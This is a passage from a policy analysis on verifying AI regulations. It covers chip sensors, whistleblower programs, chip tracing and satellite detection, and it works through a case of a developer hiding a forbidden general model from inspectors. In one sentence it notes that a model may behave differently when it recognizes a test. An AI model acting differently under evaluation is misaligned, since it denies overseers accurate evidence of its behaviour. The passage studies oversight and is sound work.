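| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Sensors, and better estimates of how much work a given reading represents |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Little new technology |
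| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between employees' answers | Little new technology |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted communications | Little new technology, but the evidence is hard to share |

Signed records from the chips would be the most complete evidence, because they could link the data to the weights and the weights to each answer. But the developer controls the chips that produce the records. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. If existing chips prove too insecure, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

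Separate devices avoid some of this problem, since inspectors can attach them to existing chips and both sides can examine their design. They are still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect raw evidence of what a cluster did, but leaves it to others to decide whether the work was allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200, including measurements of training hidden inside work declared as running a finished model.

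Sensors also leave a margin of error. A chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its top speed, depending on the job, and power draw indicates that speed only roughly. If inspectors can account for a 10,000-chip cluster's work to within 5%, the remaining 5% is equivalent to the work of 500 chips, which would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in less than three days at the H100 speeds used earlier.

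Methods that rely on people are the easiest to start with. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254, so a large secret project would have many potential witnesses. To protect them, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office run by the verifier, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. Employees could also use the visits to read the parts of the employer's declarations that concern their own work and say whether they are true. Such reports would help against technical cheating too, because somebody has to tamper with the sensors or write the false records.

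#### Finding the chips

A regulator can't apply any of these methods to chips it can't find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but had identified the facilities housing only 15% of them. They expect that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centers with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, because their cooling towers or large chillers look out of place on such small buildings. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

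New chips are easier to track, starting at the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. These checks could be in place in about a year, and the US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. A government could presumably adapt some of them for chips sold at home.

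### What a technical-only mandate can skip

Narrower rules need less evidence. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues explain that a limit on how many chips a firm may own requires only a search for hidden chips. A rule that a company must run the model it advertises requires only a check that its declarations are accurate. For a ban on certain kinds of training, the verifier must establish how much of the chips' work was training and examine that part, but doesn't need the details of the rest. For a ban on certain uses, the verifier must instead establish how much of the work was running models and examine that part, without needing the details of the training.

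Some of these shortcuts can work under a technical-only mandate. Inspectors don't need to study a climate simulation once they know it isn't an AI model, and a developer with nothing secret to protect could show them this by opening the program to them. Once inspectors have confirmed that the protein model learned from sequences and outputs only shapes, they don't need to know who uses it.

For models that use language, the regulator has to check the training data, because it can't tell from the chips what subjects a model is learning. It also has to check how the model is used, because the coding assistant may be trained on legal data and still give personal advice or write persuasion software.

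Many general models would also already exist when a mandate took effect. Barnett points out that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, partly because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Even perfect checks on new training would not stop people from using old models they had kept.

Checks on data and usage are hardest at small scale, and Baker and colleagues designed their layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They think these methods could verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the other 10% could hold as much text as 10 million novels. A few employees consulting a general model would use too little computing power for sensors to detect and involve too few people for whistleblowing to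 be reliable. Network taps and security features in chips might reveal such use, but these are among the layers that need the most development.

### A developer that declares the wrong model

Suppose a developer tells the regulator that it will train a 100-billion-parameter engineering model on 10 trillion tokens of code, physics papers and design documents. It actually trains a model of the same size on the same number of tokens, but 4 trillion of them come from conversations, novels and advice columns. It never sells the model, but 300 employees use it, including the team that deals with regulators.

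Monitoring the chips does not expose the false declaration. The developer has registered its cluster, sensors correctly detect that it is training a model, and the declared and real runs both take 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the totals match. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking whether a declared project makes sense for the firm, since a big AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations would look suspicious. This test is weaker under a technical-only mandate, because every AI company would have a good reason to take up engineering.

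The developer gives inspectors a clean set of files, so a random sample contains no forbidden text. But if the inspectors rerun part of the training on those files, the resulting weights don't match the saved checkpoints. This mismatch is the strongest evidence in the case, although proof of training data is still an immature technology. If the developer had instead disguised the conversations as engineering documents, inspectors could compare their word frequencies with those of real engineering text, or ask the developer to show where randomly chosen documents came from.

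A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as chips adding numbers in a different order and rounding them differently. The inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then rerun more of the training and ask to read the code. If serious doubts remained, they could demand that the developer pause the cluster while they investigated.

Inspectors can also test the finished weights. Scher proposes evaluating models for abilities that their declared development doesn't explain. For example, an engineering model might be very good at predicting how a couple's argument will end. But the test can only justify further investigation, because engineering text also describes people and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The developer could also submit a different model for testing, so inspectors should check that the hash of the tested weights matches the hashes of the last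 checkpoint and the model on the staff's servers.

Finally, request logs, interviews or a resident auditor could show what the 300 employees use the model for. Whether that use is illegal depends on which levers the legislature has adopted.

| Lever | Where it could expose the developer | What would be missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Product ban | At deployment, if the ban covers internal use | Little in this case, since there is no product |
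| License | At deployment, if staff use requires a license | A sworn description of the system to compare with its actual use |
| Training-data rule | At the data and the weights | Proof that the model learned from forbidden text |
| Compute condition | At the chips, if the developer uses undeclared ones or does extra work | Assurance that the declared run was the only one |
| Purchasing rule | At deployment, if the developer sells to the government and falsely certifies that it uses no restricted AI | A false claim for payment, and the whistleblower's share of the damages |

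A more careful developer would train the engineering model as declared and train the general one somewhere else. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about ten weeks, and the chips would cost around $30 million. A cluster that small might well escape satellite detection. Inspections of the declared cluster would find no violations, so the regulator would have to rely on chip sales records or a report from someone who had built the hidden cluster or used its model.

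### A light package and a heavy one

A legislature could combine the levers in a light package, with a license for human-facing services and a public summary of training data, or in a heavy package, with chip monitoring, data audits and resident inspectors at the largest developers.

| | Light package | Heavy package |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mainly office staff, test accounts and applications | Also sensors, secure computers for audits, inspectors and possibly new chips |
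| Secrecy | Firms reveal little beyond a summary | Inspectors or their software examine weights, data and code |
| Privacy | Some user records, mostly samples | Training files and logs of what staff and customers ask |
| Firms covered | Possibly thousands, most of them small | A handful of developers at first, many more if the chip threshold is low |

The cost of the heavy package depends largely on the hardware. If a sensor cost $100 to make and install (an assumed figure), fitting 4 million chips would cost $400 million, compared with the $120 billion for replacing them. The cost also depends on the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is about the size that satellites can find. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Many do no AI work, but a regulator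 would have to check them to learn which.

The developer and the regulator could limit the loss of secrecy by sharing a secure computing site where the regulator controls the machines and the developer controls what information leaves, perhaps only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features in chips. For user data, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, storing a random sample, or letting large customers hold their own logs. Privacy is the main obstacle to keeping these records, since they estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

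A government could start the light package soon, using mostly existing methods. It would reach the small companion services that a chip threshold would miss, and it would reduce how many people deal with human-facing AI. It also gives the state much less power than the heavy package. According to Barnett, steering AI in a particular direction takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, so a government that built the heavy package to favor engineering could later use it to stop or control almost any AI project. But in the worked case the light package would find nothing, because the developer offers no public service and writes its own data summary.

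Someone who accepts the safety argument against human modeling has a decisive reason to prefer the heavy package, because only that package includes checks on the model's training and its use inside the company. But much of the technology it needs isn't ready, so a legislature that adopted it now would be paying for inspectors and sensors that a determined developer could probably still get around.

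A government could add whistleblower rewards and interviews to the light package immediately, since neither needs new technology. It could also require developers to preserve their training data, code and checkpoints for later inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a firm may hesitate to cheat if inspectors can re-examine the evidence once their methods have improved. Ten trillion tokens of text take up roughly 40 terabytes, which would cost about $1,800 to store at the drive prices Baker and colleagues use. The developer would have to register hashes of the files and checkpoints during training, since otherwise it could prepare a falsified set before the inspectors came back.
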